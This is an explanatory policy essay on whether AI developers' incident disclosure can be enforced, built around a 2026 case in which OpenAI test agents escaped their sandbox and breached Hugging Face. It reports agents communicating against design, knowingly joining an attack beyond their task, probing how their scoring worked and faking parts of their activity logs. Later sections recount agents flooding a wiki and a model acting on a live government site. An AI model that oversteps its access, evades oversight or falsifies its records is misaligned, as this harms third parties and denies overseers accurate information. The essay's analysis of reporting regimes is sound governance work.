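# Incident disclosure by AI developers: can voluntary reporting commitments be enforced?

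## What counts as an AI incident, and who is told about it

AI incident disclosure is the practice of telling people outside an AI company that one of its systems has caused harm, or has acted outside the limits its operator set. The developer may report to a public authority, notify the person or business affected, or publish an account for everyone. For AI the rules on this are new and patchy, and through most of 2026 developers largely decided for themselves what to disclose and when. The subject came to general notice in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out long tasks with little supervision.)

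### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a closed environment with no internet access. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in its commercial products so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. OpenAI described what followed in a technical report of 26 August. From 8 July, agents reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, without being told to, they compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of its servers, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

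Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company told users that an autonomous agent system had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, that it had found no tampering with public models, and that they should replace their access tokens as a precaution. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know whose agents these were or which model they ran on.

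On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI received an alert on its own network on 19 July, and the next day its staff compared notes with Hugging Face and found that both companies were looking at the same credentials. In a preliminary account published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. Reuters had heard from its sources that the company knew nothing until Hugging Face's post, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The two accounts are largely compatible, because OpenAI did find the activity on its own network, but three days after Hugging Face had gone public.

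| Date (2026) | Who told whom | What |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 July | OpenAI to JFrog, a software supplier | A security flaw in JFrog's product |
| 16 July | Hugging Face to the public | A break-in by agents of unknown origin |
| 17 July | OpenAI to Hugging Face | A customer's question about its own data |
| 20 July | OpenAI to Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI to the public | Preliminary findings |
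| 28 July | OpenAI to the public | Agents had also used accounts on four other services, whose owners OpenAI was notifying |
| 26 August | OpenAI, and separately METR and Redwood Research, to the public | Full reports |

OpenAI also reported to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

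The August reports put the start of the incident weeks earlier than previous accounts had. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and tightened the controls, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of the July response had not grasped the significance of the agents' communication, and it called the whole incident a "warning shot". It conceded in the technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI staff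 had already described the May activity at Black Hat, a security conference.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the outside investigation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 that went on to join the attack. Some of these agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, but joined anyway. OpenAI had first written, in July, that the models were after the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

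The investigators, however, looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own handling of events. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they flagged it. What OpenAI's staff knew in May and June matters a good deal for disclosure, but the public's account of it comes from OpenAI, which prepared it with help from outside advisers it had engaged.

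How quickly OpenAI disclosed the incident depends on the starting date. It published one day after linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach, eight days after the breach ended, and about eight weeks after one of its teams first saw agents doing related things they should not. The published record gives no indication that OpenAI knew about the breach before 20 July and kept quiet, so this looks like a failure of detection and internal communication rather than concealment, which means knowingly withholding an incident or giving a false or incomplete account of it when disclosure is owed or promised. But if a reporting deadline runs from when "the company" learns of an incident, the rule has to specify whose knowledge counts, because here the team that saw the early signs did not run the response.

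### Incident, near miss and control incident

Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. These are working definitions, and others draw the boundaries differently. NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covered attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a survey of existing frameworks, found them inconsistent in how they define, classify and report incidents. The same event can therefore count as an incident under one framework but not under another.

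The most careful US definition so far is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an outsider uses hidden instructions to trick an agent into misbehaving, the agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. A control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

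That last condition changes when the events at OpenAI count as an incident. Under a test of outside harm, the serious incident starts on 11 July or a little before. Under the federal definition, there was very probably a control incident by 26 June, when agents first took administrator-level control of the internal service, and arguably one in late May. An episode on 8 May, when an agent in training tried to reach the internet and failed, looks more like a near miss, although one could fairly argue that the attempt itself broke the limits. The classification depends heavily on the word "significant", and the agencies have left a scale of severity to future work. Until one exists, the developer decides which incidents are significant.

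US law already defines "cybersecurity incident". In such an incident, someone has endangered the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or information, or broken the rules that protect it. The agencies treat control incidents as a separate category because the AI system is the source of the incident rather than its target. The break-in at Hugging Face was both kinds at once, but an agent might also make an unauthorised payment, move machinery or contact strangers without breaching any computer. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a real case in which an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when it should have used a practice copy.

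The separation also has a practical reason, which is that victims and developers hold different evidence. The victim of a break-in can usually see that something has happened to its systems, so a rule that asks victims to report will catch a fair share of cases. But victims may not be able to explain what happened. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions but could not tell who was behind them, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. When an AI system is the source, the developer is often the only party that can explain the event, and it may be the only one that knows of it if no outsider suffers visible damage.

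### Three audiences

Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that governments should first decide what a report is for, then base its deadline and contents on that purpose. US cyber reporting requirements did not develop this way, and only three of the 22 federal agencies that have them recognise or accept another agency's form. The October guidance on AI at least sets out separate practices for informing affected parties, government and the public.

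An affected party quickly needs a short message explaining which of its systems the developer's agents entered, which credentials they hold, whether they are still inside, and whom to call. The message can leave out the root cause. Such a notice becomes less useful by the hour. When OpenAI passed on the credentials it had found on 20 July, for example, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. A partner, meaning a business or body that works with the developer, such as a customer, a cloud host or an outside evaluator, needs to know whether to keep relying on the developer's systems in the meantime.

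Authorities want to know how dangerous the event was and whether they should step in. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, list what a government would have wanted to ask in July: how hard the test environment was to escape, how long detection took, whether there had been similar incidents before, and when and under what safeguards testing would restart. A company cannot answer most of these questions during an emergency. Where rapid reporting would interfere with repairs, Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice first and a thorough report once the event is over. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, also uses the reports it receives to help the organisation concerned, spot trends and write advice for everyone else.

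Early reports to government probably help more with the next incident than with the one being reported. If OpenAI had owed an authority a report on the control incident it found on 5 July, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet. An official would then have had about three days to read the report, understand it and act on it in time to make any difference to Hugging Face. New York and Illinois will apply a 72-hour deadline to the incidents their laws cover from the start of 2027. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the breach had ended.

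Public disclosure serves two audiences. Users need to know at once whether to change a password, while researchers, rival developers and people who run computer networks need to know the causes, but can wait some weeks for an accurate account. CERT NZ, New Zealand's computer emergency team, advises organisations to balance helping people protect themselves against giving attackers useful information, which is one reason to withhold some details at first. Early accounts are also often wrong. OpenAI's statement of 21 July referred to a "pre-release" model, but a week later the company explained that it had never planned to release it. Hugging Face published a fuller, 23-page report in late July, which Fortune (2026) covered, and OpenAI published its own a month later.

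A regulator needs a candid account of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time to prevent a repeat, but Hoefer points out that the same account would be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. This was a real concern in July. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement by the time it learned who was responsible for the breach of its systems. Its chief executive said that he saw no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* left open whether the company would withdraw its complaint.

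### What can oblige a developer to disclose

A developer's duty to disclose, where it has one, can come from several kinds of source. From the least binding to the most:

1. **A company's own policy.** The developer writes it, interprets it and can usually change it.
2. **A joint pledge.** Several developers make the same promise in public, as six did in the White House accord of September 2026, and a signatory that breaks it loses face before its peers and the government.
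3. **A code of practice.** Joining is voluntary, but a regulator stands behind the text and can treat compliance with it as evidence of compliance with the law.
4. **A contract.** A court can enforce it, though as a rule only for the other party to it and only on the terms the two agreed.
5. **A statute.** It binds every developer within its scope, willing or not, and the state can penalise a breach.

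The ranking is rough, because a vague statute may require less of a company than a well-drafted contract, and a public promise can gain legal force from other laws, such as those against misleading consumers. Government guidance like the October practices ranks below everything on the list, since publishing it doesn't commit any developer to anything. The White House has since demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately, but according to Fischer and Presta, no federal law clearly requires them to report this kind of event.

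OpenAI seems to have made most of its July disclosures under the weaker kinds of obligation, or under none. Arnold and Llerena thought that arguably no US state law required disclosure, and California officials said the incident did not meet their state's threshold, as Zaheed Kara notes in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). It is also disputed whether the EU's law required the report to the AI Office.

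### Three positions

People draw three conclusions from this record. Some would keep disclosure voluntary, because developers learn the facts first, have shown that they will publish embarrassing ones, and would only write more guardedly if forced to report. Others want a legal duty to report, because under a voluntary system companies that disclose incidents attract scrutiny that silent companies avoid. A third group, including Kara, would combine a duty to report with a safe harbour, a rule that limits the legal consequences for developers that report promptly and truthfully.

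Much of the disagreement is about facts. OpenAI disclosed its incident after the victim, Hugging Face, had already gone public, so evidence of what a developer does when nobody else has noticed has to come from the other incidents of 2026. There are also legal questions about whether anyone can enforce a pledge against a signatory that ignores it, and whether the reporting statutes cover events like this one or only catastrophes. Some developers have signed nothing and fall under no statute, and a system that binds only cooperative developers may miss the worst cases. The remaining disagreement is about incentives, namely what a company stands to lose if it hides an incident and how likely anyone is to find out.

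## The case for leaving disclosure voluntary

The case for voluntary disclosure of AI incidents consists mostly of objections to two bills that became law in 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Most of the objectors were trade associations, and hardly anyone defends voluntary disclosure as a principle. In *Senate Bill 53* (2025), the Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told California legislators that the bill's reporting duty was "vague and unworkable". CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, had made a similar complaint about SB 1047, a broader 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

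In New York, NetChoice, another trade association, asked the governor to veto the RAISE Act (Hedger, 2025, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*). Chamber of Progress and eight co-signers preferred "industry best practices" and enforcing existing laws against misuse (2025, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)*). AI Alliance (2025), an open-source association whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, warned of a "reporting and compliance bureaucracy" that would distract developers from work on the risks themselves.

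Much of this opposition was not about incident reporting. The objections in the New York letters were mainly to audits, published safety plans and liability for other people's misuse of a model, and only BSA and CalChamber criticized incident reporting directly. BSA and NetChoice were also open to some legislation, since they asked for federal rules in place of state ones. The developers disagreed among themselves too. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

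The White House's position has shifted. In early October 2026, its AI task force said it would let the industry lead on safety, according to *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer. Nguyen thinks self-regulation can work and expects the six companies in the White House accord to found a body that sets incident-response standards, much as the securities industry has its own regulator. But he thinks nobody would trust the six companies if they alone defined safety, so he would add outside members and a government overseer.

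*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that within days, after Anthropic reported the visa applications its model had filed, the task force was calling disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty. At a meeting on 12 November, the task force again discussed encouraging disclosure, this time by asking banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

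The voluntary approach also has a working example. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind the Hugging Face breach, published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose cases of models behaving in ways it did not intend. It also published six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the process also covers internal reporting of safety issues.

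### The objections to a reporting duty

In September 2026 outside researchers described roughly 17,000 posts they had found on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers where OpenAI's agents had been writing. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that a wiki filled with agents' posts fits neither category cleanly. A legislator drafting a list of reportable incidents in 2025 would probably not have included this kind.

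One objection to mandatory disclosure is that the incident categories are still changing and a statute would freeze them. Chamber of Progress and its co-signers warned that technical progress might overtake fixed criteria. AI Alliance made the same point about the rules for who has to comply. It argued that the amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to risk because models become more efficient, and it called the RAISE Act obsolete before legislators had voted on it. US agencies defined a control incident only in October 2026, a year after California set its four categories of critical safety incident. A company can revise its own framework as soon as it sees a new kind of failure.

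A legislature can avoid much of this by letting a regulator update the definitions, as Arnold and Llerena recommend. An early draft of SB 53 partly did this by letting the state's Attorney General revise the definition of a large developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that power among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, so the statute is rigid partly because the industry objected. Under the amended bill, a state department only recommends changes each year, and these concern which developers and models the law covers, not what counts as an incident.

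Legislators also responded to the complaint about over-reporting. BSA gave the example of an employee who gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) through a clerical error and changes nothing. Under the August 2025 draft, the developer would have had to report this "unauthorized access". Legislators limited the category to access that results in death or bodily injury. They also removed property damage from the loss-of-control category, which made it much harder for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face to qualify as a reportable incident.

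BSA also objected to the bill's reporting deadlines. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. BSA asked whether discovering an incident meant suspecting it, reasonably believing it had happened or confirming it. It also argued that companies would have to move people from making systems safe to meeting "short-fuse reporting requirements" while the incident was still unfolding.

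The question about discovery was fair, and New York has answered it. The RAISE Act's 72 hours run from the moment a developer determines that an incident has occurred (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This is clearer, although a company can delay the deadline by delaying the determination. The objection that reporting diverts staff seems weaker, at least against these laws. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the model was in internal use. Someone outside the response team could probably write that in an hour, and the developer can amend the report later.

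The best argument for leaving disclosure voluntary may be that a legal duty turns a candid account into the least that a company's lawyers think they can file. None of the trade associations' letters contains this argument. The closest to it is Hoefer's point that a frank report is also useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors. California's minimum is four items. In New York, Berman and Oberfield note, a reporting company can limit its liability by distinguishing what it controlled from what third parties did, and its lawyers would probably draft that passage. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face incident was far more informative than a filing of this kind.

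But a plaintiff can quote a voluntary report, such as a blog post, as easily as a mandatory filing. California also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so in that respect a company risks less by being frank with the state than in public. Nor does a short filing prevent a company from publishing a longer account afterwards. The argument holds only if the filing replaces the fuller account, which would happen only if companies came to treat the legal minimum as all that anyone could expect of them.

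State laws have converged since Hedger predicted that separate ones would create an "untenable compliance nightmare". In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with language nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), and Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in the same way. A developer can therefore classify an event once, but may have to report it three times under two different deadlines. This modest extra work is a reason to have a single federal duty rather than none.

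Hedger also objected that the RAISE Act compels speech. The letter cites *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court held that requiring businesses to give opinions on the potential harms of their websites compels speech. That reasoning seems to apply better to a published plan for reducing risk than to a dated account of a past incident.

The remaining complaint is that compliance burdens small firms most. The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page, warns of "crushing costs on startups". But SB 53's reporting duty applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which few startups could afford to do.

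### The argument that silence gives itself away

Economists have a more general argument against compulsory disclosure that applies even to a well-drafted law. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, trace it to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published independently in 1981. Grossman and Milgrom considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it at negligible cost. The seller of the best goods will prove it, because buyers would otherwise assume those goods were average. The next-best seller then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst seller is silent and buyers can infer the quality of its goods. Economists call this process unravelling. Where it works, a legal duty to disclose is redundant, and the most a government can usefully do is provide a cheap and credible way to prove quality.

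Suppose three AI developers had 0, 3 and 9 incidents last year. Outsiders know the three figures but not which developer each belongs to, and they assume that each developer that doesn't disclose its figure had the average number of incidents for the group that doesn't disclose.

| Developers still silent | Incidents outsiders assume for each | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 3 and 9 | (0 + 3 + 9) ÷ 3 = 4 | The developer with 0 publishes |
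| 3 and 9 | (3 + 9) ÷ 2 = 6 | The developer with 3 publishes |
| 9 | 9 | Silence no longer hides anything |

Suppose three developers have had zero, three and nine incidents, and outsiders know these numbers but not which developer each belongs to. Outsiders assume that a silent developer has had the average number, which is four. The developer with no incidents publishes to correct that assumption. The average for the other two then rises to six, so the developer with three, which already had a reason to publish, now has a stronger one. Once it publishes, outsiders can infer that the last developer had nine. All three totals are then known without a law requiring disclosure.

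### Why it fails inside a laboratory

The result holds only if outsiders know that a silent company has something to disclose. Diners know this about a restaurant, because every restaurant has a kitchen that is either clean or dirty. But a laboratory that announces no incidents may have had none, or may not have looked for any.

Unravelling can stop before it reaches the worst case if some developers don't know their own incident counts. Suppose each developer in the example has an even chance of not knowing its count, perhaps because nobody has reviewed the logs, and cannot prove its ignorance. Outsiders consider 0, 3 and 9 equally likely for any developer. Developers that know they had 0 or 3 incidents still publish. Any given developer has a 1/2 chance of being ignorant and a 1/6 chance of knowing that it had nine incidents, so a silent developer is three times as likely to be ignorant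 as to be hiding nine. Outsiders expect four incidents from an ignorant developer, so they expect (3 × 4 + 9) ÷ 4 = 5.25 from a silent one. A developer with nine incidents therefore does better by staying silent than by publishing.

Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective brought the wiki incident to light by finding the posts and publishing a report; nobody had inferred it from OpenAI's silence. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's voluntary framework followed 11 days after the acknowledgement, so it is stronger evidence of what a company does after outsiders expose an incident than of what it would do unprompted. GovAI observes that the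 public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers themselves. The public did not infer any of these incidents from a developer's silence.

The case against mandates also depends on the developer knowing its own record. Hotz and Xiao note that it assumes perfectly informed firms, but OpenAI was not perfectly informed, given the signs it missed in May.

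The disclosure also has to be truthful, or at least easy to check. A buyer can inspect a used car, but outsiders have no comparable way to verify a laboratory's claim of zero incidents, because the laboratory holds the logs. If a developer with nine incidents can announce none without much risk, outsiders have little reason to believe such an announcement even when it is true, and an honest developer loses its reason to make one.

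Disclosure also has drawbacks for the developer. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way of enforcing AI safety, which gives companies another reason to hesitate before describing their own failures. Suppose, in the original example, that publishing hurts a developer as much as being credited with three and a half extra incidents. The developer with none still publishes, because doing so lowers the number outsiders credit it with by four. The developer with three would lower its number by only three, so it stays silent. Outsiders then credit both remaining developers with six incidents and can't tell which of them has the worst record.

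*No news is good news* presents a mathematical model of a manager deciding over time what to tell investors. Proving good news costs money, so the manager cannot do it continuously, and unravelling never happens. A laboratory would likewise have to prove "no incidents" again every week. In the model, the risk of litigation can make investors less suspicious of silence, presumably because they expect the fear of a lawsuit to make the manager disclose bad news.

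Other industries give further reason for doubt. Hotz and Xiao ask why companies would spend money fighting disclosure rules if disclosure were profitable, as American used-car dealers, restaurants and hospitals all did. When Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in the late 1990s, sales became more sensitive to hygiene and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. Evidently, diners had not already worked out how clean restaurants were from whether they chose to display certificates. The AI industry has lobbied too. One campaign group put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since the group may have cared more about other parts of the bill than about disclosure.

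Later theory doesn't favour a purely voluntary system for bad news, which incidents are almost by definition. Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue, in *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure*, found that the efficient policy requires firms to disclose news below a certain threshold and lets them choose whether to disclose good news.

Arnold and Llerena reply more directly to the voluntary case, arguing that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face greater scrutiny than less cooperative ones. In the example, outsiders would judge the developer that admits to three incidents more harshly and take little notice of the one that has not disclosed its nine, which reverses the incentive that unravelling depends on. A legal duty would reduce this penalty by making every covered developer report, but it probably wouldn't remove it, because a developer that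 monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that barely looks.

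## The case for a legal duty to report

Supporters of a legal duty to report start from how little governments know. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, write that AI companies understand the technology much better than governments do, and that companies may be reluctant to close this gap by disclosing serious failures. After the Hugging Face break-in, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* raised the question of how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it, which nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer. The companies' own knowledge is incomplete, as OpenAI's missed signals show, but they have logs that governments lack.

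Legislators can adopt a reporting duty before they know what else to require. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A reporting duty would give governments evidence in the meantime and leave developers free to choose their own safety methods. This seems to appeal to Republicans as well as Democrats. By late July 2026, three House bills contained a reporting duty, all with a Republican sponsor. One supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, praised Representative Nathaniel Moran for proposing a window into dangerous models "without dictating how companies innovate" (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*).

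Incidents can also harm outsiders, and a company that counts only its own losses will tell them less than they would want to know. Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion, shut it down and warn its users because of a test that only OpenAI had chosen to run. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told KQED that this was the first very big example of a capable model breaking out "in a way that actually harmed a third party".

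Other developers can also learn from a report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argued that information about failures shows where safeguards don't work, and the events of 2026 lend this some support. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), developers responded to OpenAI's disclosure by quickly identifying similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. If OpenAI had told its rivals in late May what its agents were doing, the rivals might have started looking two months sooner. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, accepts in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that managing these risks requires timely notification of the right people.

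A duty to report is most needed for models that nobody outside the company can see. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. They think the gap between internal and public models may grow as developers use AI to speed up their research. A regulator who watched only released products would have missed most of what happened in July. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, but in August it drew a similar conclusion and asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for events such as break-ins (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

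The office of Sen. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also made an argument about fairness, describing the law as turning developers' voluntary commitments into legal requirements to create "a level playing field". Gounardes and Bores (2025), the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, answered the complaint that such rules are unworkable in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, pointing to the dozens of developers that had signed the EU's code of practice. Those signatures are good evidence that companies can accept a reporting duty, but weaker evidence that the duty will cover many incidents, since the wiki incident didn't fit cleanly into either of the code's categories.

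### The circularity of narrow triggers

A reporting law needs a trigger, a description of the events that a developer must report. In California, New York and Illinois, three of the four triggers require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena object that if developers report only deaths and massive damage, the government will learn little that it didn't already know. The remaining trigger covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that often nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event points to greater danger, without the investigation that the report is supposed to prompt.

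Something similar happened with Hugging Face, where California judged the incident before the best evidence was public. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public information whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 10 August, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. The outside investigators' report, published 16 days later, found among other things that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That finding bears directly on deception, but it doesn't settle whether the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which may be the condition the official had in mind.

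California's form makes this worse by requiring the developer to state "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident", according to the statute's text at Counsel Stack. The developer must therefore first decide that a contested definition applies, and it has a strong incentive to decide that it doesn't.

Removing the harm requirement would not be enough. Before New York adopted California's language, its bill covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author said this could include events that had not yet led to harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. But a developer would still have had to establish that the risk had increased before it knew whether it had to report the incident.

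A law can require developers to report incidents they suspect but haven't proved. Under Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), for example, the reporting deadline would run from when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred. It would probably be better to require reports of events that staff can observe directly, such as an agent entering a system it had no permission to use. On 5 July OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and they could have reported this without knowing why it had happened.

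An observable trigger for reporting also works regardless of who is right about the cause. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that the models did not outsmart the people overseeing them, and blames faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented. Thallam still thinks Congress could plausibly set up incident reporting. If the duty depended on deception, a developer that agreed with Thallam about the cause could decide in good faith that it had nothing to report.

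### GovAI's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara's policy brief for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, appeared in September 2026. By then the public also knew of agents that had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Kara makes seven recommendations, most of which address the kind of failure seen in the OpenAI case.

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses. When one of OpenAI's agents tried to reach the internet on 8 May and failed, the company very probably owed nobody a report under state law.
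2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. KQED reads California's law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, while Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably didn't apply. A clear rule would end the argument.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI let investigators in voluntarily, but it also agreed their remit. Calvin told Mission Local that they did a good job but "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". The EU's rules don't require an outside investigation either.
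4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it. Hugging Face published its notice without knowing whose agents had broken in, and the public learned that they were OpenAI's only five days later.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve. An investigator who arrives weeks afterwards depends on records that only the developer holds.
6. Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports, because companies fear that their own words will be used against them.
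7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry. OpenAI resumed testing two days after the discovery of 5 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

The wider reporting triggers matter most, because an authority can't investigate an event it doesn't know about. The requirement to plan repairs would probably not have protected Hugging Face, because no regulator could have reviewed a plan in two days. The requirement would have helped only if testing had to stop until the review was finished.

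Independent investigation is the most demanding of the seven, and it could bring the circularity back if the developer judges which incidents are "sufficiently serious", because it could avoid an investigation by judging that none were. The developer would lose that option if it had to briefly report every incident and near miss to an authority, which then decided which ones to investigate.

### LawAI's design

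Arnold and Llerena propose much the same arrangement: the less work a report takes, the more kinds of events developers would have to report. Where a law requires only a few lines, as the state laws do, developers would report a wide range of events. They would report only today's narrow categories of events where a report takes substantial work.

Under their broad trigger, a developer would have to report an event if the information would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. An event could qualify because it was unexpected, showed advanced ability in a field such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even without harm. Deception would be sufficient but not necessary to require a report.

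The same design includes a two-stage report, with a simple notice followed by a thorough account. A few severe incidents would need a rapid law enforcement response, but Arnold and Llerena think many others, including the one at Hugging Face, could follow a slower timetable. That seems too slow for the notice itself, at least while agents may still be active.

Under this design, OpenAI would have owed a short notice about its agents' messages in late May and another after 5 July. An official who had both notices might have asked whether they were connected, which the leaders of OpenAI's July response did not realise. But this assumes that the staff who saw the early signs would have recognised them as reportable, and on 27 June the on-call staff thought the test could continue.

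Arnold and Llerena would also give a regulator rulemaking and investigative powers. Rulemaking power would let it add new kinds of event as they appear and drop those that are now well understood. Investigative power would let it get details that the form omits. This largely addresses the worry that a company's lawyers will file as little as they can, since officials could demand the rest. It would also help officials check compliance. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local.

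Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June, before the break-in, and it has most of these parts, including triggers without harm, follow-up reports and subpoenas. It also shows a weakness of relying on a regulator. The duty would not apply to any developer until the Secretary of Commerce had designated the models and companies it covers, so an unwilling Secretary could block it by designating none.

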